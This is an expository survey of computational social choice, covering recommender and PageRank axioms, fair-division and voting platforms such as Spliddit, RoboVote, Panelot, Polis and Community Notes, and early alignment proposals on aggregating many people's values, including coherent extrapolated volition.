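### Arrow's conditions for film ratings

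A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict what one person, the active user, will like. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, adapted Arrow's conditions to this problem:

- The system makes a prediction for every title that anyone has rated.
- If all the other users rate one title above another, the prediction does too.
- The predicted order of two titles that the active user hasn't rated depends only on the ratings of those two and of titles the active user has rated.
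- Multiplying one user's ratings by a positive number, or adding a number to them all, doesn't change the predicted order.

The last condition reflects Arrow's view that different people's utilities are not comparable. Suppose one user gives film X a 9 and film Y a 5, and another gives them 6 and 7. X has the higher average, 7.5 against 6. If the second user expresses the same opinion with a wider range of scores and gives 2 and 10, the averages become 5.5 and 7.5, and Y wins.

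Pennock and colleagues concluded that, with at least three unrated titles, the only method that meets all four conditions is to copy the preferences of one other user. The system may choose a user with similar tastes. If that user hasn't rated some titles, a second user decides those, much as in the priority lists that Doyle and Wellman found for default rules. Making one user a dictator is less objectionable here than in politics, since the prediction has to suit only one person, but it means the system ignores most of its data.

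The proof is only a sketch, and the condition about scales seems too weak to support the conclusion. A system could put each user's ratings on a common scale, using only titles that the active user has also rated, and then average them. This appears to meet all four conditions without copying any one user. The conclusion does follow if the predictions must also stay the same when a user changes scale only for titles that the active user has not rated.

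Pennock and colleagues show that a recommender system must use a weighted average of users' ratings if it may compare the size of one user's rating differences with another's. The early recommenders GroupLens and Ringo already used such averages, with weights based on similarity, so the theorem gave a justification for existing practice. Harsanyi's theorem also leads to weighted averages, but it allows negative weights as well, which could suit users with opposite tastes.

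### Web pages as voters and candidates

Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links between them. In *Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2005) treated each link as a vote. Every page is then both a voter and a candidate, and a vote from a highly ranked page counts for more.

PageRank ranks web pages by the share of time a reader would spend on each if they kept following links at random. Suppose A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. In the long run, the reader spends 40 per cent of the time on A, 40 per cent on C and 20 per cent on B. A and B each have one incoming link, but the reader always goes from C to A and goes from A to B only half the time.

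Altman and Tennenholtz reversed Arrow's approach: they started with an existing algorithm and looked for simple conditions that only it meets. They found five:

- The names of the pages don't matter.
- A page that links to itself moves ahead of any page it was tied with, and the order of the other pages stays the same.
- A page can vote through a committee of new pages that all link to the pages it supports, without changing the ranking.
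- If two pages have the same outgoing links, and no page links to both, merging them doesn't change the order of the others.
- If several equally ranked pages link only to one intermediary, which links to the same number of pages, they can link to those pages directly, one each, without changing the order.

"Ranking Systems: The PageRank Axioms" proved that PageRank is the only ranking method that meets five axioms, provided a reader can get from any page to any other. The theorem shows what someone accepts by using PageRank, but not that they should accept it. For instance, one axiom rewards pages for linking to themselves, which a search engine trying to resist spam might not want to do.

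Arrow's approach produced another impossibility result for ranking web pages. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008) showed that no general ranking rule can meet two conditions at once. Roughly, the first requires a page with more or stronger supporters to rank higher, and the second requires the order of two pages to depend only on how their supporters rank against each other. A rule can meet both if the first condition is replaced with a weaker version.

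### A field gets a name

Researchers in several disciplines had been working on related problems. Besides the Georgia Tech group, Bernard Monjardet and Olivier Hudry had led early work on how hard it is to combine preferences. Complexity theorists had classified the complexity of Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules, AI researchers were studying votes among software agents, and logicians were working on judgment aggregation. Brandt and colleagues write that publications were isolated in the 1990s and increased suddenly in the early 2000s, as the subject's relevance to AI and electronic commerce became clear.

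In *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues date the field's name to 2006, when Amsterdam hosted the first International Workshop on Computational Social Choice (COMSOC). The workshop's announcement was the first text to use the term for a research area. Around the same time, Yann Chevaleyre and colleagues made the first attempt to classify the research, by type of decision problem and by technique. The field's handbook, published in 2016, took more than four years to prepare. It had 36 authors and 19 chapters, and about half of it dealt with voting.

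Hemaspaandra's *Computational Social Choice and Computational Complexity* (2018) compares the 2003 and 2017 programmes of AAMAS, a leading conference on software agents. The 2003 table of contents did not contain "social choice", "election" or any form of "vote". In 2017 computational social choice had four sessions, more than any other topic, with 21 papers. Some of the difference may be due to labels, since the field had no name in 2003, but authors writing about voting would probably still have used ordinary words like "vote" and "election" in their titles. The comparison covers only one conference, so it doesn't measure the growth of the whole field.

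### Estimating a correct ranking

The field also revived the old idea that voting can reveal a correct answer. The medieval philosopher Ramon Llull thought it could show which candidate was best in the eyes of God, and Condorcet's jury theorem rests on a similar idea. In 1988 Peyton Young justified Kemeny's rule in a similar way. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each voter orders each pair of alternatives correctly with the same probability *p* above one half. Errors are independent, and a voter whose answers form a cycle starts again. Each pairwise agreement between a possible ranking and a ballot then multiplies that ranking's likelihood by *p*, and each disagreement multiplies it by 1 − *p*. The ranking with the fewest disagreements is therefore the most likely to have produced the ballots.

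In the search example, the three engines' lists contain 18 pairwise comparisons. The Kemeny ranking disagrees with 4 of them and the Borda ranking with 5. If *p* is 0.6, the Kemeny ranking is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as the Borda ranking to have produced the lists.

A researcher can therefore choose a rule by modelling how voters make mistakes, instead of listing conditions that the rule should meet. The rule may choose poorly if the model is wrong, for instance if it assumes that voters' mistakes are independent. Search engines that use similar methods may make the same mistakes, and a spammer may try to fool several at once. Researchers later ran experiments on crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks online, to see how submitted answers differ from the correct ones. The approach doesn't help when there is no correct answer to estimate, such as when a group is choosing what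 to drink with lunch.

### Incomplete ballots, committees and cakes

Classical theory usually assumes that every voter ranks every alternative. Computer scientists asked how much of this information a rule needs. Suppose three voters in a five-voter Borda election have ranked A over B over C. A has 6 points, B has 3 and C has 0. C can no longer win, because the last two ballots can give it at most 4 points. B can win only if both remaining voters put B first and A last. If one of them says that A isn't their last choice, B can at best tie. The organisers may therefore learn almost as much from one yes-or-no answer as from two full rankings.

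Ranking every possible committee is impractical. Fifty candidates can form more than two million committees of five, so voters need a shorter way to express their preferences. Voting separately on each part of a decision is simple, but it can produce the result that every voter considers worst. Suppose a town may build a pool, a library and a park. Each of three voters wants a different two of them, and every voter thinks building all three would be the worst result because of the cost. Each project gets two votes out of three, so the town builds them all.

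Electing a committee also raises the question of representation. If 60 voters support one list of five candidates, 40 support another, and the five candidates with the most votes win, the larger group takes every seat. A proportional result would give it three. This problem does not arise when there is only one winner, so committee rules need additional conditions about how well the committee represents groups of voters.

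Fair division, the study of how to share goods, also became part of the field. Brandt and colleagues say that researchers do not always treat it as part of classical social choice, and that it joined the new field because of how the research community developed. Two people can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses. In 1961 Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described a method for any number of people. A knife moves slowly across the cake, and the first person who thinks the piece behind it is worth an equal share takes that piece. The others then repeat the process with the rest.

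Fair division can give everyone at least an equal share by their own valuation, without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. It can therefore use strengths of preference without the common scale that Arrow rejected. Goods that can't be cut are harder to divide fairly, because if two people both want one house, whoever goes without will envy the other. Even when a fair division exists, it may be hard to find, since two people can divide twenty items in about a million ways.

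### A computer proof of Arrow's theorem

In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer to prove Arrow's theorem. They first showed that if a rule meets Arrow's conditions for some number of voters and alternatives, another rule must meet them with one fewer voter or one fewer alternative, down to two voters and three alternatives. So if no rule works for two voters and three alternatives, none works for any larger case. To go from four alternatives to three, for example, one can have every voter rank the fourth last. The smaller rule clearly keeps unanimity and independence, but proving that it has no dictator takes more care.

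The small case is still too large to check one rule at a time. Each of the two voters has 6 possible rankings, so there are 36 profiles. If ties are not allowed and the result is always one of the same 6 rankings, there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. Checking a billion per second would take more than 300 billion years.

Tang and Lin turned the conditions into a satisfiability problem, the same kind of problem that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had used to prove that manipulation can be hard. The basic variables record whether the result for a given profile puts one alternative above another. Each condition becomes a set of clauses:

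- If both voters rank A above B, the result must too.
- If two profiles contain the same rankings of A and B, their results must order A and B in the same way.
- If a result puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C.
- For each voter, at least one result must differ from that voter's ranking.

Any assignment that satisfied all the clauses would describe a rule that meets Arrow's conditions. The problem had about 35,000 variables and 100,000 clauses. Although satisfiability is NP-complete, a standard program showed in less than a second that no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

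Tang and Lin were mainly interested in the step from small cases to large ones, but according to Endriss (2024), in *Automated Reasoning 3*, their main influence came from automating the small case. Other researchers applied the technique to new theorems, and in 2011 Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss built a fully automated search for impossibility theorems about ranking sets of objects. The method also works for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, again starting from two voters and three alternatives, though Endriss (2024), in *Automated Reasoning 2*, calls the proofs that extend the result to larger cases "tricky". A mathematician still has to show that the small case is enough.

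### Mathematical interest and practical use

Much of this work could be criticised on the grounds that researchers chose problems for their mathematical interest. Hemaspaandra, a complexity theorist, acknowledges that his own field benefited. Complexity theorists had long studied the class that contains Dodgson's rule, but its hardest known problems were artificial, such as deciding whether an odd number of formulas in a list are satisfiable. Dodgson's rule gave them a natural example. Hemaspaandra points out that nobody "rigged" it, because Dodgson proposed it long before complexity theory existed. The problem was therefore not contrived, though this doesn't show that anyone needs to run Dodgson elections.

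Hemaspaandra also concedes that classifying problems by complexity has weaknesses in theory and in application. Brandt and colleagues accept in their 2012 survey that computational hardness gives only limited protection against manipulation, but they defend the idea for having inspired a lot of research. Moulin recommended the handbook to his fellow economists for its discussion of "the computational limits of their art", but he did so in its foreword, and forewords rarely criticise the books they introduce.

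Applications offer a better answer to the objection. In the handbook's introduction, Brandt and colleagues mention matching junior doctors to hospitals, sharing bandwidth between computer processes, and combining students' assessments of one another's work. They also argue that computing is a good place to test voting rules because political systems are difficult to change, while the designer of a low-stakes program can switch rules freely. Dwork and colleagues did something similar with web search. After proving that Kemeny's rule was too hard to compute exactly, they designed faster methods and compared them on real queries.

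## Collective-decision platforms built by computer scientists

Some researchers in computational social choice tried out their methods by building public websites. Ariel Procaccia helped create three of the best known: Spliddit, which divides rent and possessions; RoboVote, which runs polls; and Panelot, which selects citizens' assemblies. Cities and social media companies also adopted algorithms that combine many people's judgements, and these affected far more people than the websites did.

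### Spliddit

Procaccia and Jonathan Goldman, then an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University, launched the website Spliddit in November 2014. Their paper *Spliddit* (Goldman and Procaccia, 2014) explains how the site divides rent. Each housemate splits the total rent among the rooms according to what each room is worth to them. The site then assigns the rooms and sets prices so that the division is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another room at its price.

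Suppose Maya and Tom rent a flat for 1,000 a month. Maya values the large room at 700 and the small one at 300, while Tom values them at 600 and 400. Maya should get the large room, and any price for it between 600 and 700 is envy-free. Spliddit's original algorithm raised the prices of rooms that too many people wanted and lowered the prices of the others. Starting from 500 each, both housemates want the large room until its price reaches 600, when Tom likes the two rooms equally. The algorithm stops there, so Maya pays 100 less than her room is worth to her, and Tom pays exactly what his is worth to him.

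*Robust Rental Harmony* criticises Spliddit for prices that tend to be "on the boundary of envy". Tom would envy Maya if he valued the large room even slightly more than he said. Gal, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Which is the fairest (rent division) of them All?*, also concluded that envy-freeness alone doesn't ensure results that people find acceptable. They proposed choosing among the envy-free divisions using a further criterion of social justice. One such criterion is to maximise the smallest gain, which sets the price at 650 and gives each housemate a gain of 50.

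This method isn't strategyproof. If Maya declares that the large room is worth only 620 to her, the price falls to 610. But if she declares less than 600, she loses the room, so lying is risky unless she knows Tom's values. Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, suggests that housemates who don't know each other's preferences may therefore want to be honest.

To divide an inheritance, each heir spreads 1,000 points over the items. Since items that can't be cut may rule out an envy-free division, the first version of Spliddit used the strongest of these guarantees that was possible:

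- Nobody envies anyone else.
- Each of *n* heirs gets at least 1/*n* of their own points.
- Each heir gets at least their maximin share, the most they could secure by dividing the items into *n* bundles and taking whichever bundle the others left.

Even the maximin share is occasionally impossible to give everyone, but Procaccia and Junxing Wang had proved that everyone can always get at least two thirds of it. The algorithm picked a division with the highest total points among those that met the chosen guarantee.

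A user found a simple case in which the result was clearly unfair. The weakness appears when three heirs each put 200 points on each of five items. Any division of five items into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one item, so the maximin share is 200. Giving one heir three items and the others one each meets this guarantee. Every division has the same total, so the algorithm might choose this one.

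In May 2016, Spliddit switched to maximum Nash welfare, which selects the division with the highest product of the heirs' points. If three heirs each value five items at 200 points apiece, splitting the items 3, 1 and 1 gives 600 × 200 × 200, or 24 million. Splitting them 2, 2 and 1 gives 400 × 400 × 200, or 32 million, so the method selects the more even division.

The new method guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, meaning that no heir would envy another's bundle once some single item was removed from it. If an heir would still envy a bundle no matter which item was removed, then giving that heir the item with the lowest ratio of its owner's value to the envious heir's value would raise the product of the heirs' values, so the original division could not have had the highest product. Multiplying all of one heir's values by ten does not change which division is chosen, so the method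 avoids Arrow's objection to adding up utilities.

Finding the division with the highest product is computationally hard, but *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes an implementation that worked well on real cases. By 2017, according to Shah, Spliddit had attracted more than 100,000 users and solved more than 35,000 problems, over 25,000 of them about rent. It had also added taxi fares and chores, the latter after doctors and nurses asked for help assigning shifts.

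Spliddit's tool for sharing credit requires at least four people because of an impossibility theorem. Each person reports how the others should divide the credit among themselves, and nobody's report affects their own share. If one division agrees with everyone's report, the tool must return it. With three people, no rule that meets these conditions can always allocate exactly 100 per cent of the credit.

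### RoboVote

Procaccia, Nisarg Shah and two colleagues launched RoboVote on 7 November 2016, the day before the US presidential election. *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods* (Spice, 2016) describes two types of poll. Groups use objective polls to find a correct answer, such as which company will have the highest earnings. These polls use methods that build on Condorcet's idea that a ballot is evidence about the correct answer. Groups use subjective polls to find the option that gives people the most satisfaction, such as where to have lunch.

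In a subjective poll, voters submit rankings, and RoboVote assumes that each ranking reflects hidden utilities. *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting* (Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) scales each voter's utilities to add up to 1 and examines how bad a choice could be, given only the rankings. One measure is distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to that of the chosen option.

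In the earlier example, three of five voters rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. If A wins, the worst case is that A's supporters value all three options equally, at 1/3 each, while B's supporters value only B. The totals are then 1 for A and 3 for B, a ratio of 3. If B wins, the worst case is that A's supporters value only A while B's supporters value all three equally. B then totals 2/3 and A totals 3⅔, a ratio of 5.5. Nobody ranks C first, so C may be worth nothing to anyone and its ratio has no limit. A rule that minimises distortion therefore elects A, the Condorcet winner, although Borda elects B.

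For polls that choose several options, RoboVote minimises regret, which is the difference between the best possible welfare and the welfare achieved, instead of distortion, which is the ratio between them. Caragiannis and colleagues found that this rule did better on average than all the others they tested, even when they measured distortion. The rule is NP-hard to compute, but they could state its guarantee briefly. In one example, the site tells users that the chosen set of options has a total value within 0.2 of the highest possible, and that no other set has a better guarantee. On this scale, all voters' values for all the options add up to 1.

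Such a guarantee depends on giving every voter the same total utility. A voter who cares a lot about lunch counts no more than one who barely cares, so RoboVote assumes an answer to the old question of how to compare different people's utilities. The worst cases can also be very bad. With a hundred options and one winner, the best deterministic rule has a distortion of at least about 1,600. A grant abstract on Grantome proposes redesigning ballots to reveal more about voters' utilities without requiring much more effort.

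### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how a city should spend part of its budget. A team at Stanford University led by Ashish Goel built an online voting platform for this, which US cities including New York and Chicago have used. It supports several types of ballot, including knapsack voting, in which each voter picks a set of projects that fits within the budget. This makes voters consider costs, which they could ignore if they were only naming five favourites.

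Goel and colleagues (2019) proved in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* that voters do best by voting honestly if they care only about how much money goes to the projects on their own list, and if the city can partly fund the last project selected. Honest voting doesn't protect minorities, however, because the usual greedy count funds projects in order of votes until the money runs out.

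Suppose 100 residents are dividing 100,000 among projects that cost 20,000 each. The 60 who live in the north support five local projects, and the 40 in the south support five others. The greedy count funds all five northern projects and none in the south, just as a majority can take every seat on a committee.

Computer scientists developed the method of equal shares to prevent this. It gives each resident an equal part of the budget, here 1,000. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their own shares. In the simplest version, supporters split the cost as evenly as they can, and the method first funds the project that costs its supporters least per person. A northern project costs its 60 supporters 333.33 each, so they can afford three. A southern project costs its 40 supporters 500 each, so they can afford two.

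| | Votes per project | Cost per supporter | Funded by greedy count | Funded by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern projects | 60 | 333.33 | 5 | 3 |
| Southern projects | 40 | 500 | 0 | 2 |

Prices rarely divide this neatly. If each project cost 22,000, the north could afford two and the south one, leaving 34,000 unspent. The Polish town of Wieliczka used equal shares in its Green Million vote in 2023, and *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting (2023)* describes how it dealt with leftover money. The count is repeated with one more unit of money per voter each time, until no further project would fit in the budget or the winning projects cost more than the real budget. If they cost more, the previous result stands. In the example, both groups can afford another project once each resident has 1,100. The total would then rise from 66,000 to 110,000, so the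 town would go back to three projects and still leave 34,000 unspent.

Aarau in Switzerland also used equal shares in 2023, to divide 50,000 francs among 33 proposals. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens (2023)* reports that about 1,800 of roughly 22,000 residents voted. The method funded 17 projects, whereas the greedy count would have funded 7 that were more expensive on average. Every district received some money, which would not have happened under the greedy count. Świecie in Poland, Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands have since used the method, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience (2025)*.

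This broader distribution means that some popular projects lose. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises? (2024)* applied equal shares to votes from past elections and found that it often rejected top-four projects that the greedy count would have funded. In *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, Nelissen (2023) recounted 35 elections there. Equal shares did better on every measure of fairness he studied, with a small loss in total satisfaction. These recounts use the original ballots, but people might vote differently if they knew that another rule would apply.

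### Panelot and citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who meet to discuss a public question and recommend policy. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but few accept, and some groups, such as graduates, accept more often than others. Organisers therefore set quotas for characteristics such as age, gender and education, and an algorithm selects a panel of volunteers that meets the quotas.

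Quotas usually make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being selected. If eight of ten volunteers are graduates and a panel of four must include two non-graduates, both non-graduates are certain to serve, while each graduate has a 25 per cent chance. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that earlier algorithms made the chances far more unequal than necessary. These algorithms added people one at a time and were designed mainly to find any panel that met the quotas.

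Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. There are far too many possible panels to list, but a lottery over relatively few can achieve the fairest chances. The algorithm finds such a lottery in steps:

1. Start with a few valid panels and calculate the fairest lottery over them.
2. Search for the valid panel that would improve the lottery most.
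3. Add it and recalculate, stopping when no other panel would help.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the Sortition Foundation's previous algorithm on data from ten assemblies. In nine, the old algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. In one of them, 312 people volunteered for 35 places, so the average chance of selection was 11.2 per cent. The lowest chance was 6.7 per cent under LEXIMIN and at most 0.32 per cent under the old algorithm. Finding a valid panel is NP-hard in general, but LEXIMIN took between one second and 67 minutes on these data.

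In June 2021, Procaccia announced Panelot, a free website that runs LEXIMIN. By then the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used the algorithm to select more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers converted the algorithm's output into a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, and lottery machines drew the winning panel's three-digit number in public. Volunteers could check their chances by counting how many of the panels included them.

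LEXIMIN has weaknesses that its designers' first tests didn't measure. In the example with ten volunteers, a graduate who claimed not to have a degree would raise their chance of selection from 25 to 67 per cent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition (2024)* attributes this vulnerability to LEXIMIN's raising low chances without regard for high ones. In a large pool, a liar may become almost certain to be selected. LEXIMIN also uses only a few distinct panels, so two volunteers may nearly always serve together.

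de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose giving every valid panel the same chance. They explain this to organisers as drawing people at random, checking the quotas, and drawing again until a panel passes. Doing so literally would take far too long, so their algorithm counts the possible panels and uses the counts to speed up the search. It worked on 78 of 86 real cases. Its panels contained a wider variety of people than LEXIMIN's and were less open to manipulation, but the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent, compared with 8.0 per cent under LEXIMIN. Panelot was still in use in April 2026, when de Azevedo and Gölz were adding the new algorithm to it.

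### Polis

Polis, an open-source platform that began in Seattle in 2012, collects opinions from large groups instead of choosing a winner. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. They can't reply to one another, which removes the usual opportunity for arguments.

The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to reduce this table to the two dimensions that account for most of the variation in the votes. Each participant becomes a point on a map, near others who voted similarly. A clustering algorithm then divides the points into a few groups.

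To find statements that appeal to every group, Polis estimates each group's rate of agreement as (agree votes + 1)/(all votes + 2), then multiplies the rates together. The added numbers prevent a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. Suppose one group has 80 members, the other has 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Overall agreement | Score across groups |
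|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 76 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 78% | 0.13 |
| Second statement | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.47 |

The first statement leads in a majority count, but the second has a much higher product. As with Spliddit's inheritances, the product falls sharply when anyone is left with almost nothing. However, the result depends on how the algorithm divides people into groups. If it split the small group into two similar ones, that group's low rate of agreement would count twice. Someone who disliked a statement could also recruit a few people to form a new group against it.

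Volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology movement used Polis in vTaiwan, a consultation process they ran with the government. In a 2015 consultation on the dispute between Uber and the taxi industry, supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups on the map, but participants kept submitting statements, and those that won support from both sides concerned matters such as insurance and safety. Officials and companies then discussed the results in a public meeting, and the government later adopted new rules along similar lines. The government was free to ignore the results, unlike those of Aarau's binding vote, and anyone could take part, without the quotas of a citizens' assembly. Researchers later used Polis to collect principles for a language model.

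### Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. Twitter, as X was then called, started it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Users write notes and rate other people's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Simply showing notes with a high average rating could let the larger political side decide which notes appear.

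X instead uses what researchers call a bridging algorithm, which looks for approval from people who usually disagree. Its central formula predicts the rating that a user gives a note:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(user) + *i*(note) + *f*(user) × *f*(note)

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*(user) measures how generously the user tends to rate. The two *f* values represent viewpoint, and their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way. The algorithm estimates these values from the ratings, without anyone labelling users as left or right. It then ranks notes by *i*(note), the part of their helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. The basic version shows notes that score at least 0.4.

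Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, ten have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally generous, and the baseline is 0.3. The 90 find the first note helpful and the ten don't, so its average rating is 0.9. The formula fits these ratings by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a score of 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. A second note averages 0.8 in each group, which gives it a viewpoint of 0 and a score of 0.5. Only the second note appears, despite its lower average. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to pass.

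Few notes meet this high standard. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025 and found that X published fewer than 10 per cent of them. Some of the rest were presumably bad, but others may have been accurate notes on subjects where the two sides disagree, or may have had too few ratings. The average delay before a note appeared fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, but most posts stop spreading long before then.

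Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, studied about 40,000 posts. After a note appeared, a post received about 46 per cent fewer reposts than they estimated it would have had without one. Over the post's whole lifetime the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Lowering the threshold for showing notes would make them appear sooner and in greater numbers, but would weaken the requirement that people with different viewpoints agree.

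### From theorems to working services

NP-hardness has hindered these platforms less than Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's work might suggest. Dividing an inheritance, choosing several options on RoboVote and selecting an assembly are all NP-hard, but modern optimisation software solves most of the cases that users submit. Protecting against dishonest reports has been harder. Few of these systems are strategyproof, and Panelot's designers began to study manipulation closely only after organisations were using the platform.

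Designers often chose methods partly for how easily they could explain them. Goldman and Procaccia gave Spliddit one algorithm for each task, even where several good ones existed, partly so that they could explain its guarantee clearly. On its website, Aarau explained equal shares before the vote and afterwards showed how much each district had received. Researchers had tested both explanations in a laboratory experiment that also influenced the city's choice of ballot.

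The people who evaluated these systems had often helped to build them. Procaccia worked on both Spliddit and the study of its rent divisions, and Gölz helped to develop both LEXIMIN and its proposed replacement. Their comparisons use real data and methods that others can inspect, but the comparisons mostly measure properties that the designers chose to value. Outsiders have scrutinized Community Notes more, because X publishes the algorithm and the ratings.

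Free services also need someone to maintain them. Hill (2015, *Selectricity Retired*) closed an earlier voting site after eight years because its founders had moved on and its outdated software was no longer safe to run. Spliddit's public code relies on a commercial optimiser from IBM and on versions of Ruby and Rails from 2012 and 2013, so it would also need updating to stay secure. A newer polling site, published in January by Pref.Tools (2026), adapts existing open-source code for voting rules, committee elections and equal shares. Its developers wrote it with help from an AI model, and such help may make these sites cheaper to build and repair.

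## 2001 to 2020: early alignment and machine-ethics writing on many people's values

Spliddit and RoboVote handle one decision at a time, for people who have chosen to use them. From about 2001, a few writers on AI asked how a hypothetical machine that made decisions affecting everyone should act when people's values conflict. Most of them worked outside computational social choice, and their early proposals used little voting theory. After about 2016, some authors began to cite the impossibility theorems, and others built small working systems.

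### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), wrote a long proposal for what he called Friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) described what such an AI should aim for. He argued that it should work out what humanity would want. He opposed giving it a list of moral principles because programmers would leave things out, might be unable to correct their mistakes, and had no right to more influence than anyone else.

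Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people, his extrapolated volition would not include the murder. Growing up together means that the AI also models how people would influence one another, which amounts to simulating a debate before the vote.

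The AI would act only where these extrapolated volitions cohere. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement among volitions that are predictable and free of self-contradiction, with no strong disagreement. He denied that this was majority voting, since a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing about a specific result.

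This is only part of an aggregation rule, because it lists what counts (the number of people on each side and the strength and clarity of their wishes) but gives no formula for combining them. Comparing the strength of different people's wishes requires the common scale that Arrow had rejected, and Yudkowsky didn't propose one. With such a scale, Arrow's theorem would not apply, because the rule would use more than rankings and could leave some questions undecided. Like a supermajority requirement, the rule would also favour whatever happens if the AI does nothing.

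Yudkowsky withdrew even these rules two days after describing them, because he decided that a requirement to compromise might be too hard to remove later, since removing it would itself require a compromise. He now wanted the starting process mainly to determine what process people would prefer, and then replace itself with that one. But it would still need some way of combining people's views to choose the replacement.

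Yudkowsky also saw that a majority might abuse this power. If 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent group, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, which he thought would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He expected at least three of any ten rights he wrote down to be wrong. He considered letting each person's extrapolated volition govern only that person, but thought a collective process could later switch to an individual one, but not the other way round. As a safeguard, he discussed a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

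Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version in which the AI acts to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the proposal's main problems. If they don't, the outcome depends on the aggregation rule, which Yudkowsky left open.

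### Whose values, and with what weights

In 2010, Nick Tarleton presented coherent extrapolated volition as a "meta-level" approach to machine ethics, in which programmers specify a way of finding values instead of the values themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called this approach indirect normativity. He asked whose volitions the AI should extrapolate, and beyond the obvious case of living adults he raised those of embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, animals and future people. Yudkowsky would have started with the humans alive today and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees, so anyone left out at the start would have no vote on their own admission.

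Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used a more definite rule in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. For a machine that serves many people, he started from Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to a weighted sum of their utilities. He noted that a household robot that gave everyone's needs equal weight might go to help people in Somalia instead of cooking its owner's dinner, so few people would buy one. Some people also want others to suffer, and Russell, like Harsanyi, was inclined to leave such wishes out of the sum. Excluding them is a moral judgement that does not follow from the theorem.

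### Weights that depend on predictions

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about how likely each outcome is. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what happens when they disagree. His example was two countries or companies deciding whether to share one powerful AI system or build competing ones. They would want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would give one party more, by its own estimate, without giving another party less.

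In his example, Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will look red to the robot and gives green a 10 per cent chance, while Bob believes the reverse.

| Agreement | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a coin for the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
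| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the last agreement, which is effectively a bet. A robot that adds up their utilities with fixed weights can't carry it out. With equal weights, splitting the cake is worth 20 and giving it all to one person is worth 15, so the robot always splits it. If one person's weight is above two thirds, that person always gets the whole cake.

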